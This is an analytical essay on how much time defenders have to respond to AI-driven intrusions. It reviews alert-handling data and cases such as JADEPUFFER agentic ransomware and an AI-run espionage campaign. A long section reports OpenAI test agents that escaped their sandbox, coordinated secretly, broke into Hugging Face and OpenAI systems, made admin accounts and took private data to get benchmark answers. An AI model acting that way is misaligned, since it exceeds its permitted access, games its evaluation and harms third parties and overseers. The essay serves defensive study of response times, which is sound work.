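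A team can't easily judge from a single accuracy figure whether to trust the model's verdict. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested models working alone on recorded alerts. On one set of 35, OpenAI's GPT-5 was 97% accurate but missed one of the only five real attacks. On another set, it caught 96% of the real attacks and raised no false alarms. GPT-5 is well behind the current models, which may do better.

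Crowley found that 79% of security teams use AI or machine learning, but only 36% have made it part of a defined workflow. In Kohgadai's survey, 57% of teams that use AI require a person to review every verdict before closing the alert. This review is sensible while the models still miss attacks, but it means that alerts again have to wait for a person.

### What makes responses slower

Arctic Wolf's figures show fewer alerts per hour outside business hours than during them. The company reports that 51% of alerts arrive outside business hours, which it defines as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m., Monday to Friday. Those hours make up 45 of the week's 168, so an even spread would put 73% of alerts outside them. The 51% figure therefore doesn't support Arctic Wolf's conclusion that attackers prefer to strike outside business hours.

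But the 51% figure may understate the problem. Arctic Wolf attributes almost all the extra weekday alerts to harmless activity and says a threat is as likely at a weekend as on a weekday. If real attacks are also spread evenly over day and night, nearly three quarters of them would happen outside an ordinary office team's working hours.

Many organisations pay another company to monitor their security at night. In AirMDR's *The Lean Security Team Index* (2026), a vendor survey of 141 leaders at companies with 100 to 2,000 employees, half had a provider that would respond at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. Some of the others may have their own night shift. For those that don't, an alert on Friday evening could wait more than 60 hours.

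The number of alerts also limits how much time each one gets. The median organisation in Kohgadai's survey receives about 100 a day and leaves 22% of them uninvestigated. Investigating the other 78 for 45 minutes each would take almost 59 hours, which is a full eight-hour day for more than seven analysts. Yet 18% of teams have fewer than five full-time analysts. Many teams presumably close alerts after a much shorter look, and 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later turned out to matter.

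*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports that large operations face tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction are real compromises. Even after filtering, Arctic Wolf confirmed a threat in only 2% of more than 9,000 investigations. An analyst who has just dismissed 49 false alarms may well give the fiftieth alert less attention.

Sometimes the response doesn't start with an internal alert. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, 52% of victims detected the intrusion themselves and 34% heard about it from an outside organisation. For the second group, cutting the time alerts wait in the queue from 55 minutes to five would have made almost no difference, because the outside warning typically came weeks after the intruder got in.

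Unclear authority causes the delay that organisations could most easily remove. An analyst can be sure that an attack is real and still not know who may disconnect the system that takes customers' orders. Crowley found no standard arrangement for incident response. Some organisations keep a response team inside the security operations centre, some draw in staff from elsewhere when needed, and some have a separate team. At each hand-off, people may wait for somebody else to act.

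Security teams mostly keep automation away from systems that would be expensive to disconnect. Kohgadai reports that among teams that use AI, 30% let it carry out low-risk actions and another 13% also allow medium-risk ones, but none gives it full autonomy. The decision to disconnect a production system therefore still waits for a manager, who may be asleep. Naming in advance who can disconnect each system, with a deputy for every hour of the week, would cost little.

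### What a two-minute decision is worth

People usually make more mistakes when they hurry, but there is little good evidence on how many more a security analyst makes with only two minutes to decide. The Cloud Security Alliance's trial provides limited evidence about workload, but not about deadlines, because it varied the tools and not the time allowed. Under simulated alert fatigue, the completeness of investigations fell by 29% for analysts without AI and by 16% for those with it.

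The earlier shutdown example, with a 10% chance that the alarm is real and $10 million lost at minute five, shows how much accuracy matters. Suppose that an analyst takes a two-minute look, then either shuts the system down or dismisses the alarm, and is right with probability a whether or not the attack is real. The expected cost of the analyst's mistakes is

(1 − a) × (0.9 × $500,000 + 0.1 × $10 million) = (1 − a) × $1.45 million

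| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Shut down without looking | $450,000 |
| Two-minute look, right 70% of the time | $435,000 |
| Two-minute look, right 86% of the time | $203,000 |
| Isolate first, then check | $10,000 |

The 86% accuracy figure comes from the trial, where analysts without AI fully investigated the first alert. If hurrying cut their accuracy to 70%, the two-minute decision would be worth only $15,000, and below 69% the company would do better to shut down without asking anyone. Isolation that always works is better than relying on the analyst unless the analyst is right more than 99% of the time. Isolation that fails one time in five costs $210,000, about the same as relying on an analyst who is right 86% of the time.

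These numbers suggest that when defenders have two minutes to respond, it is usually best to isolate the machine and then take longer to think. A quick human decision is more useful when isolating the machine would do serious harm or when the analyst already knows the system well.

More time helps only if people use it to get better evidence. In March 2023, customers of 3CX, which makes business phone software, saw security alerts about an official update that attackers had tampered with. The update carried the company's genuine digital signature, and many customers took the alerts for false alarms. In *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, Vuksan (2026) uses the breach to argue that AI systems need stronger evidence before they close an alert. The same applies to people, since many customers misjudged these alerts even though they had days to assess them.

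### When the defence does the damage

Fast defensive action can do more harm than an attack if it reaches too many machines at once. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update meant to help its software recognise new attacks. Windows computers that loaded it crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already affected 8.5 million machines.

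Withdrawing the update in 78 minutes was a respectable human response by the standards of the teams described above, but it protected only the machines that hadn't yet loaded it. Many of the others couldn't stay running long enough to receive a correction, so staff had to repair them by hand, often one at a time. CrowdStrike said more than 97% of its Windows sensors were back online by 25 July, six days after the update.

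CrowdStrike had tested the update with software that contained its own bug, and then released it to everyone at once. If it had started with 1% of those machines and waited 78 minutes, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The other 99% would have gone without the new protection for those 78 minutes, a delay that matters during a fast attack but usually does little harm.

Automatically isolating a single workstation is much less risky than acting on many machines at once, because a mistake affects only that workstation. Limiting how many machines an automated defence can act on at once matters more than slowing it down.

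### Response times for comparison with AI attacks

Measured from the alert, current defenders fall into four rough groups:

| Defender | Time from alert to response |
|---|---|
| Software that isolates a workstation by itself | 2 to 4 minutes |
| A professional monitoring team with automatic tools | About 13 minutes |
| A typical team | 1 to 2 hours, before anyone carries out the response |
| A team working without automation | 6 to 16 hours |

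The first, second and fourth rows use vendors' own data. The third is the sum of the waiting and investigation times in Kohgadai's survey, with medians for the lower end and means for the upper. It excludes any wait for permission. A team with nobody on duty at the weekend can take days.

An attack that reaches its point of no return ten minutes after the alert would beat almost every team that waits for a person to respond. A typical team with three hours could investigate and still have most of an hour to decide, provided someone was awake to read the alert.

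## Break-ins carried out largely by AI agents

A human intruder has to read the results of each step of a break-in and decide what to try next. An AI agent can do this in seconds, so defenders lose pauses that they might have used. By late 2026, attacks by AI agents were no longer isolated cases. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes recent intruders who used agent software for highly automated break-ins. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns in which autonomous agents broke into several kinds of system with standard tools. Published times from three earlier operations allow at least a rough estimate of how long defenders had to decide.

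### The Amazon cloud break-in of November 2025

On 28 November 2025, an attacker found working login details in publicly readable storage and used them to enter an organisation's account on Amazon's cloud service. Brucato and Clark (2026), in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, reconstructed the attack for Sysdig, a cloud security company:

| Hours and minutes | What the attacker did |
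|---|---|
| 0:00 | Obtained the login details |
| 0:06 | Failed to take on two administrator roles but succeeded with three other roles |
| 0:08 | Took over an administrator's account |
| 0:11 | Created a new administrator account |
| 0:58–1:51 | Ran AI models at the victim's expense |
| 1:05–1:35 | Searched widely through stored secrets and data |
| 1:42 | Started an expensive computer, which ran for five minutes |
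| 1:51 | Lost access |

Sysdig's software has a rule that flags new login keys, which the attacker created at minute 8. Suppose that the alert came then (D = 8) and that disabling the attacker's accounts took 2 minutes (A = 2). The window depends heavily on the choice of the point of no return:

| Assumed point of no return | H | W |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator rights | 8 minutes | None |
| Wide search begins | 65 minutes | 55 minutes |
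| Wide search ends | 95 minutes | 85 minutes |

The start of the wide search is the most reasonable choice, because the victim can revoke administrator rights but can't take back copied data. Even so, 55 minutes may overstate the time defenders had. The stolen login let the attacker read much of the account from the beginning, and Brucato and Clark list the kinds of data the attacker collected but don't say when each was taken.

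In Kohgadai's survey, alerts waited a median of 23 minutes in the queue and took a median of 45 minutes to investigate. At that pace, a team would have acted at minute 78, 13 minutes after the search began. A monitoring team that responded 13 minutes after the alert would have finished by minute 21. The attacker actually lost access at minute 111, though Brucato and Clark don't say who cut it off.

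Waiting would also have made the response harder. The 19 compromised identities were five user accounts and 14 sessions in which the attacker took on one of six roles. That makes 11 distinct accounts and roles, any of which might have let the attacker back in. By minute 8 the attacker had used only about five of them. A defender who spent the whole 55 minutes deciding might therefore have needed more than two minutes to respond.

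Some of the harm was easy to undo. The expensive computer cost $32.77 an hour, so running it for five minutes cost less than $3. A month of unnoticed use would have cost about $23,600, but the victim could have stopped the loss at any time by switching the computer off.

### JADEPUFFER

On 1 July 2026, Sysdig made public a ransomware attack by an operator it calls JADEPUFFER. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, presents the attack as the first documented case of extortion that a language model ran from start to finish. The agent broke into an internet-facing server for building AI applications, then used it to attack a second server, which held a company's production database.

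The log of one episode on the second server shows the agent's pace:

| Time (UTC) | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 19:34:24 | Created an administrator account with a faulty password entry |
| 19:34:36 | Tried to log in and failed |
| 19:34:48 | Tested two possible causes of the failure at once |
| 19:35:07 | Deleted the account and created it again correctly |
| 19:35:18 | Logged in |

The whole sequence took 54 seconds, and the much-quoted 31 seconds cover just one repair, from the failed login to the corrected attempt. After that, the agent still had a lot to do before it could damage anything. ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* reports that Roey Eliyahu, who runs Salt Security, concluded from this speed that the time between the first warning and serious damage is now "measured in seconds, not hours", but the log doesn't support that conclusion.

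In Clark's account, the agent next spent about eight minutes looking for a way out of the database into the machine hosting it. It then encrypted 1,342 configuration records and deleted the originals. The encryption key appeared once on the agent's screen, but the agent neither saved it nor sent it anywhere, so paying the ransom could not have brought the records back. Once the originals were deleted, only a separate backup could have restored them. The agent went on to delete entire databases. It wrote in its notes that it had copied the data elsewhere first, but Clark found no evidence of a copy.

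If those events happened in the order Clark gives, the deletion came at least nine minutes after the agent first tried to create the account. If that first attempt had set off an alert and the response took two minutes, defenders would have had about seven minutes to decide. A monitoring team that needed 13 minutes would have been too late. Software that isolates a machine in two to four minutes would have been fast enough, but most teams won't let software disconnect a production database. Blocking only the server's connections from the internet might have stopped the agent while the company's own applications kept running.

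An alert on the first server would have given defenders much more time, although Clark gives no total duration. The agent issued more than 600 separate sets of commands. At the logged episode's average pace of 13.5 seconds a step, 600 steps would take 2 hours 15 minutes.

The agent was slower on a harder problem. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes a second attack in which the agent failed to download its ransomware and wrote seven successive versions of its scripts to get around the problem. This took about five and a half minutes, or 55 seconds a version. At that pace, 600 steps would take nine hours. Both totals assume the agent worked on one thing at a time without stopping, but Clark mentions sessions weeks apart, so the range of two to nine hours is only a rough guide to the agent's working time.

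The first server was almost certainly a honeypot, a decoy that researchers leave exposed to watch attackers, although Clark never calls it one. Clark writes that the agent saved a stolen file "inside the jail", where Sysdig logged it as a captured artifact, and responded to "planted" text. The operator also broke into the same server again in July through the same flaw, after Sysdig had published an account of the first attack. A company that knew about the break-in would be unlikely to have left the flaw open. Sysdig's researchers do run decoys, and SecurityWeek's *Honeypot Surprise* covers an earlier discovery they made with one.

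An attack goes faster on a decoy than elsewhere because nobody resists and the passwords are easy to find. The estimate of two to nine hours is therefore probably too short for a well-defended company. The seven-minute estimate is less affected because those events took place on the second server, which Clark says belonged to a real victim.

Decoys are also an inexpensive way for defenders to gain time. Nobody has a normal reason to log in to one, so an alarm from a decoy is very likely to be real. Defenders therefore have a much stronger case for acting before checking than they do with an ordinary alarm.

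### The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed

In mid-September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected a spying operation that used its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

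Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and approved the main escalations, such as moving from scanning a network to breaking in. The published examples compare the working time of the AI with that of its operators:

| Stage | AI working alone | Human review and approval |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness, breaking in and exploring | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
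| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

At its peak, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic's announcement first said "thousands of requests per second", which the company corrected a day later. At three requests per second, 3,600 requests would take 20 minutes rather than a second or two. The corrected rate is still faster than a person could type, but the requests were mostly small steps in tasks that took hours.

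For a spying victim, the point of no return for each batch of valuable data comes when that batch leaves. Suppose an alert came when the agent logged in to the database, the download happened halfway through the two to six hours of extraction, and cutting the agent off took two minutes. The victim would have had between 58 minutes and just under three hours to decide. Many security teams could investigate an alert in that time. An earlier alert, during the break-in, would have given them longer.

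The pause for operators to approve what to steal may not have given the victim any extra time. In Anthropic's example, the AI downloaded the complete results to a "local system" and sorted them before the operators approved the final selection. If "local system" meant the attackers' own machine, the data had left the victim's network before the AI stopped for approval.

Anthropic was also a defender here, because it could cut off the attackers' accounts. Its investigation took ten days, 40 to 120 times as long as extracting one database, but it banned accounts during that time as it identified them. Bans are a good stopgap because they can protect many victims at once. However, they only work when the model runs on the provider's own service, and attackers can avoid them by running a downloaded model on their own computers.

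### Where agents save time

An agent saves the most time on attacks made up of many short steps. Suppose a break-in takes 100 steps, each of which needs 10 seconds of computer time, and a human intruder pauses for two minutes between steps. JADEPUFFER's agent averaged 13.5 seconds a step in all. The advantage shrinks if the attacker must also copy a large database for an hour, and shrinks again if the agent has to wait for its operator:

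| Invented attack | Human | Agent | Human time ÷ agent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 3 hours 37 minutes | 23 minutes | 9.6 |
| The same, plus an hour of copying | 4 hours 37 minutes | 1 hour 23 minutes | 3.4 |
| The same, but the agent also waits ten minutes for each of five approvals | 4 hours 37 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.1 |

So agents will probably shorten H most in attacks that end with quick damage, such as deleting a database, and least in thefts of very large amounts of data.

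Agents also don't need to sleep. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware attack in which agents did in less than 10 hours what would normally take human operators around two weeks. Two weeks is 336 hours, so the agents were about 34 times faster in calendar time. But people work only about 80 hours in two working weeks, and the agents were eight times faster by that measure. If the human operators would have kept office hours, much of the gain came from working through nights and weekends.

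Agents also have the advantage of working in parallel. In the same attack, they worked on different layers of the company's defences at once and exchanged findings through shared files. This shortens a single attack only where one step doesn't depend on the result of another. Working on 30 targets at once, as the spies did, doesn't shorten the attack on any one of them.

Defenders can also lose time at the other end of the window. The agents in Unit 42's case set up overlapping ways back in across five kinds of system, so the victim had to find and close all of them. Unit 42 recommends closing them simultaneously with software prepared in advance. Otherwise, A increases and leaves a smaller H.

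Other operations with published totals also took hours or days. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* reports that Google's investigators found one attacker's agents had compromised thousands of login credentials in under six hours and dealt with technical problems without an operator. *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a case from the security company Sygnia in which AI helped a lone attacker carry out in 72 hours an attack that would otherwise have taken weeks. These totals are upper limits on H, because the main harm may have come well before the operations ended.

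### What still slows agents down

Quick repairs help an agent only if it notices the error. In the espionage campaign, Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. The operators had to check every result, which used up some of the time the AI had saved. The attacker in the Amazon case tried to enter accounts with made-up numbers such as 123456789012, which Brucato and Clark take as a sign that a language model invented them.

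Errors can also alert the defender sooner. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems in eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in the coding agent Codex, completed 31.7% of the tasks that begin with a first foothold, and 46.3% when given more concrete hints. The systems often failed at long chains of steps, gave different results from run to run, and set off decoys. The main results track success by the number of steps rather than by minutes, so they can't be used to estimate H.

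Faster reasoning doesn't speed up the systems an agent has to use. The Amazon attacker tried five times to start a more powerful computer and failed because Amazon had none free. The timeline has no entries between minute 11 and minute 58. The attacker may have been doing something the summary leaves out, but if not, those 47 minutes gave the defender more time than any other part of the attack.

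Attackers choose how much time to spend on approvals. Anthropic estimates that human operators made four to six critical decisions per target in the espionage campaign. The reviews were short, but Anthropic's figures of 2 to 20 minutes don't seem to include time spent waiting for an operator, who may be asleep when an agent finishes at 3 a.m. Spies have a good reason to accept the delay, since an agent's mistake could expose an operation they want to keep secret, but a criminal who only wants to destroy a database and demand money has much less to lose from a mistake.

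Some of the victim's rules can stop an agent regardless of its speed. In Unit 42's case, the attackers tried to plant hidden access in the files that set up the company's cloud systems, but rules protecting those files from unapproved changes blocked the attempt. When a change needs a second person's approval, the attacker has to wait for the defender, who can take as long as necessary.

Better models will probably remove many of the delays that errors cause. Brucato and Clark expect invented details to become rarer, and models have improved considerably since the espionage campaign of September 2025. Copying a lot of data will still take time, and so will getting any approval the victim requires, unless the agent can bypass it. Defenders who want dependable time to decide should therefore rely on those delays rather than on the agent's mistakes.

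### Which objections affect the timing

According to ITPro, Clark told the press that a human set up the infrastructure for JADEPUFFER, found the initial credentials and chose the victim, which is more human work than the phrase "agentic ransomware" suggests. This work limits how many such attacks one criminal can prepare, but it barely affects the decision window, because H starts with the first hostile act against the victim. Preparation on the attacker's own machines gives the victim no time to respond. If the operator stole the database password from the victim, H would have started with that theft, but Clark doesn't know where the password came from.

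In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), Aaron Walton of the security company Expel adds that the operator looks unskilled, since nobody made sure that the encryption key was saved. This kind of incompetence makes an attack worse for the victim. If the operator had kept the key, the victim could perhaps have recovered the records by paying. Without it, the loss became permanent as soon as the agent deleted the originals. Defenders therefore can't count on extortionists to keep data recoverable, even when doing so is in the extortionists' interest.

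The age of the flaws affects the timing. JADEPUFFER's agent exploited weaknesses that the owners could have fixed long before, including one from 2021 and a default key that had been public since 2020. An agent that has to find a new weakness inside the network will usually take longer, which gives the defender more time. The estimates above therefore apply best to neglected systems, but they could also apply to a well-maintained one if the attacker already knows of a new flaw when the attack begins.

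Sysdig inferred the use of AI in both of its cases. In the Amazon case, Brucato and Clark concluded that a language model wrote a script partly because the attacker produced it so quickly, so that speed can't also be evidence that AI makes attackers faster. They also cite invented account numbers, a link to a code library that doesn't exist, and a session that the attacker named after Claude. But a skilled person with prepared tools could also gain administrator rights in eight minutes. The average criminal in 2025 took 29 minutes to break out, and many were presumably much quicker.

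The inference is stronger for JADEPUFFER because the agent's code contained long explanations of its own choices, and its repairs addressed the specific cause of each failure. Clark argues that a person would need much longer than 31 seconds to make such a repair, but gives no timed comparison. A person with an AI assistant might work that fast once, but probably not hundreds of times.

Whether an AI or a person carried out an attack matters for predicting how quickly other AI agents will attack, though it doesn't change how much time the victim had. Anthropic had the most direct evidence of AI use, because the attackers ran its model, and each main stage of that campaign took hours. The seven-minute estimate comes from a case in which researchers had to infer the AI's role from the commands left behind.

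## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack, and the agents went looking for the answers. OpenAI's technical report says that 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

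Either Hugging Face or OpenAI could have stopped this attack. Hugging Face had only hours to act once the agents were running code on its machines. OpenAI, which ran the agents and could switch them off, had seen warning signs for more than six weeks. The technical report gives UTC times for most of the main events, often to the minute, which makes it possible to estimate how long each company had to act.

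### OpenAI's chances to stop the agents

On 26 May, agents reached the internet from a research environment that was supposed to keep them off it. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed some of this access and saw an agent using an internal server to exchange notes with other agents. The technical report mentions no decision about whether to stop the work.

On 27 June, security software raised an alert about unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the same kind of server to pass messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. They apparently didn't know that agents had gained administrator rights on the server the evening before.

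Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the server and it stopped working. At 19:50 the next day, responders opened a security incident. This time they found the administrator-level break-in and took the server offline. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after they opened the incident. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached the internet again.

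| Date | What OpenAI staff knew | What they decided | Time until agents first ran code at Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents had reached the internet and exchanged notes | No decision reported | About 46 days |
| 27 June | Agents were scanning the internal network | Let the run continue | 14 days |
| 5 July | Agents had taken over an internal server | Rebuild the server | Nearly 6 days |
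| 7 July | The rebuilt server was working | Resume the tests | At least 4 days |

Even if the shutdown had taken a full day to carry out, the staff who saw the June alert would have had 13 days to decide on it.

The response on 5 July was fast, but it treated the break-in mainly as a software flaw. OpenAI fixed the flaw and then ran the same kind of test with agents that had already learned to look for ways around their limits. According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at that point about the agents' message board or how much it mattered. Responders at the company had found the board eight days earlier, on 27 June.

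### Thirteen hours inside Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face's own machines began on a Saturday:

| Time (UTC) | Outcome | Time since agents first ran code |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain internal credentials | 11 hours 29 minutes before |
| Saturday, 16:07 | Agents first run code on a Hugging Face machine | 0 |
| Around midnight | Agents can list the contents of a cluster with administrator-level access | About 8 hours |
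| Early Sunday | Agents have administrative access across several clusters | Under 13 hours |
| Sunday, 17:28 | A 731 MB private dataset reaches OpenAI's systems | 25 hours 21 minutes |
| Monday 13 July, 00:50 | Agents have downloaded private source code | 32 hours 43 minutes |
| Monday, 14:14 | Last action that Hugging Face reconstructed | 46 hours 7 minutes |

An administrator of a cluster, a group of machines that a company manages as one system, can usually change or delete whatever runs on it. For an attacker who wants to destroy something, 13 hours is therefore a reasonable H. These agents were looking for test answers, so their point of no return came when they took private data out, and they had taken some of it by the Sunday afternoon.

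The 13 hours also depend on when the clock starts. The agents obtained the first internal credentials at 04:38, and an alert then would have come about a day before they gained administrative access to several clusters. Even an alert at 16:07 would have left plenty of time. If cutting off the affected machines took an hour, W would have been nearly 12 hours, while a typical security team needs one to two hours to pick up and investigate an alert.

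The damage was limited given how much access the agents had. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected to hacking tests. They also took credentials, which Hugging Face could cancel, and source code, which it couldn't get back. A criminal with the same access would probably have done much more harm in the same time.

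### How Hugging Face detected and analysed the attack

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". That most likely means Monday 13 July. The agents were active until 14:14 that day. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the agents rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed a path, so the defenders must have been responding before the activity ended.

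If Monday is right, D was between 32 and 46 hours, counted from when the agents first ran code. The last chance to keep them out of the clusters had passed at least 19 hours before anyone at Hugging Face knew of the attack. The company also had little or no chance to stop the agents from downloading the source code, which they had done by 00:50 on Monday.

A language model that Hugging Face uses to sort through its security data was the first to detect the break-in, based on a combination of several signals. Afterwards, the company changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that weekend alerts could previously wait, although the disclosure doesn't say whether this one did. If it did, paging a responder on Saturday would have been the simplest way to gain a day of decision time.

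AI also shortened the investigation. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* counts 17,613 actions in about 6,280 clusters of related actions between 9 and 13 July. The daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show 7,677 actions on 11 July alone, an average of one every 11 seconds. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), but defenders still had to work out which had succeeded. An analyst who spent ten seconds on each action would need 49 hours to read all 17,613. Hugging Face says its AI agents did in hours what would usually take days.

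The company lost some of that advantage at the start. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run on their own computers. The disclosure doesn't give the length of the delay. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need it, which seems sensible, since doing so during an attack would take time away from the response.

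Faster analysis could shorten A by helping defenders find every credential the agents had taken and every machine they had reached, though it could not have recovered the hours that passed before detection.

### How OpenAI connected the breach to its own agents

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it didn't know which model had carried it out or who was running it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer who wanted to know whether its own data was affected.

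OpenAI's next alert came at 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, which was 5:03 a.m. in San Francisco. By then, eleven and a half days had passed since the agents reached the internet on 8 July. The alert had nothing to do with Hugging Face. Agents had started attacking OpenAI's own research systems, and security software had noticed unusual account activity. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, 5 hours 34 minutes after the alert. The agents used the time well:

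| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Outcome | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 14:43 | Agents have obtained 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 15:59 | Agents control the machine that hosts an internal server | 3 hours 56 minutes |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account | 4 hours 45 minutes |
| 17:34 | Agents solve a hacking task they had been set | 5 hours 31 minutes |
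| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the tests | 5 hours 34 minutes |

OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face on 20 July, partly by accident. Its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled some because of a break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI realised from this exchange that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day and called the incident "unprecedented" (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

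Stopping the agents completely took much longer than stopping the first tests. Responders deleted the new administrator account at 00:55 on 20 July, and removed 22 such accounts in total. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down everything that used the family of models mainly responsible, but on 29 July it found one more version still in use. So A was about five and a half hours if it ends with the first stop order, and ten days if it ends when the last of these models was shut down.

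### Did speed or misjudgement cost more?

Speed clearly mattered at Hugging Face. The agents gained administrative access to several clusters in less than 13 hours, while the company took 32 to 46 hours to notice. If the agents had worked a quarter as fast, they would have needed about 52 hours, and the Monday alert would have come before they had that access. Human attackers who stopped work for the weekend might have been detected while they were still on the first machine.

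OpenAI's repair in early July is also evidence that speed matters. The company spent two days closing the routes it knew about, and agents found another within about a day of the tests resuming. On 19 July, agents obtained 956 secrets while staff were still investigating. Defenders who reconstruct an agent's actions one step at a time will often be working from out-of-date information.

But OpenAI's staff did not run out of time in May or June. They noticed the warning signs and, on 27 June, investigated an alert and decided the run could continue. Agents working at a quarter of the speed would have given them more days to revisit that decision, but nothing in the technical report suggests that they were planning to. Faster analysts wouldn't have helped much either, since the analysts had already found the right explanation for the alert but misjudged what it meant.

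That judgement is defensible because ExploitGym is designed to make agents hack, so an alert about hacking during a run can look like a sign that the test is working. The technical report doesn't give the number of similar alerts, but responders may have correctly dismissed many of them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

Even without hindsight, a pause would have cost little compared with the possible harm. To use invented figures, if a pause cost $100,000 in lost work and a break-in at another company did $10 million of harm, then by the earlier formula, C / (C + L), pausing would be worthwhile if the chance of a break-in was above about 1%. The chance was surely higher than that, because the agents had already reached the internet a month earlier and were now moving around the internal network in ways nobody intended.

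A stronger objection is that a pause on 27 June might only have delayed the breach. OpenAI interrupted the agents on 5 July, but they were back on the internet within three days. A longer pause would have prevented the attack only if OpenAI had used it to learn why the agents kept looking for ways out, or to build a much better barrier. I think OpenAI would probably have learned enough, because the message board was already there to read, but this is a guess.

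Misjudged signals did more harm than the speed of the attack, because a correct decision by OpenAI at any point before 11 July could have prevented what happened at Hugging Face. This conclusion applies less well to attacks by criminals. OpenAI had six weeks of warning because it was running the agents itself. A company attacked by somebody else's agents will usually learn of the attack only when it reaches its own systems, as Hugging Face did, so the 13 hours are the relevant figure for such a company.

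### OpenAI's new rules on the clock

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, sets out two time limits. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

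A third limit followed in November. Under the measures in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a research job's model output stops within 35 seconds of a halt order. Together, the three limits add up to 60 minutes 35 seconds. The following table compares this total with three earlier times, on the generous assumption that the monitoring system notices the first hostile act immediately:

| Harm to prevent | H | Time to spare after the pause |
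|---|---|---|
| Administrative access at Hugging Face | 13 hours | Just under 12 hours |
| Wide search for data in the Amazon cloud break-in | 65 minutes | 4 minutes 25 seconds |
| Administrator rights in the same break-in | 8 minutes | None, because the pause comes 53 minutes late |

The rules would therefore have been fast enough for the Hugging Face attack, even if each stage had taken several times as long as planned. They would be too slow for an eight-minute attack. The alert could come 22 minutes after the harm, and even an instant alert would leave less than eight minutes for a decision that may take 30.

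OpenAI's own alert of 19 July is a better test than an assumed alert. If responders had received it as a top-priority page at 12:03 and followed the rules, they would have paused the tests by 12:34, more than two hours before the agents had the 956 secrets. In this case, the rule would have made a large difference without anyone having to think faster, because staff who are still unsure after half an hour must stop the test. They can then investigate for as long as they like. Pausing is a good interim step because staff can restart the test later and no customer depends on it.

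It is less clear that the rule would have changed the decision on 27 June. The alert that day was accurate, and responders found an explanation for it. If "false positive" means that nothing unusual happened, responders would have had to pause the run. If it also covers unusual behaviour that a test seems to explain, they could have reached the same conclusion within 30 minutes and let the run continue. OpenAI is writing criteria for which behaviour requires escalation, including attempts to cross a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, and these criteria probably matter more than the length of the time limit.

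OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. If the alert and decision had taken an hour, a full day's warning would have left about 23 hours before the breach. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after the incident, when it knew what to look for. A monitor's performance on unfamiliar behaviour is harder to predict.

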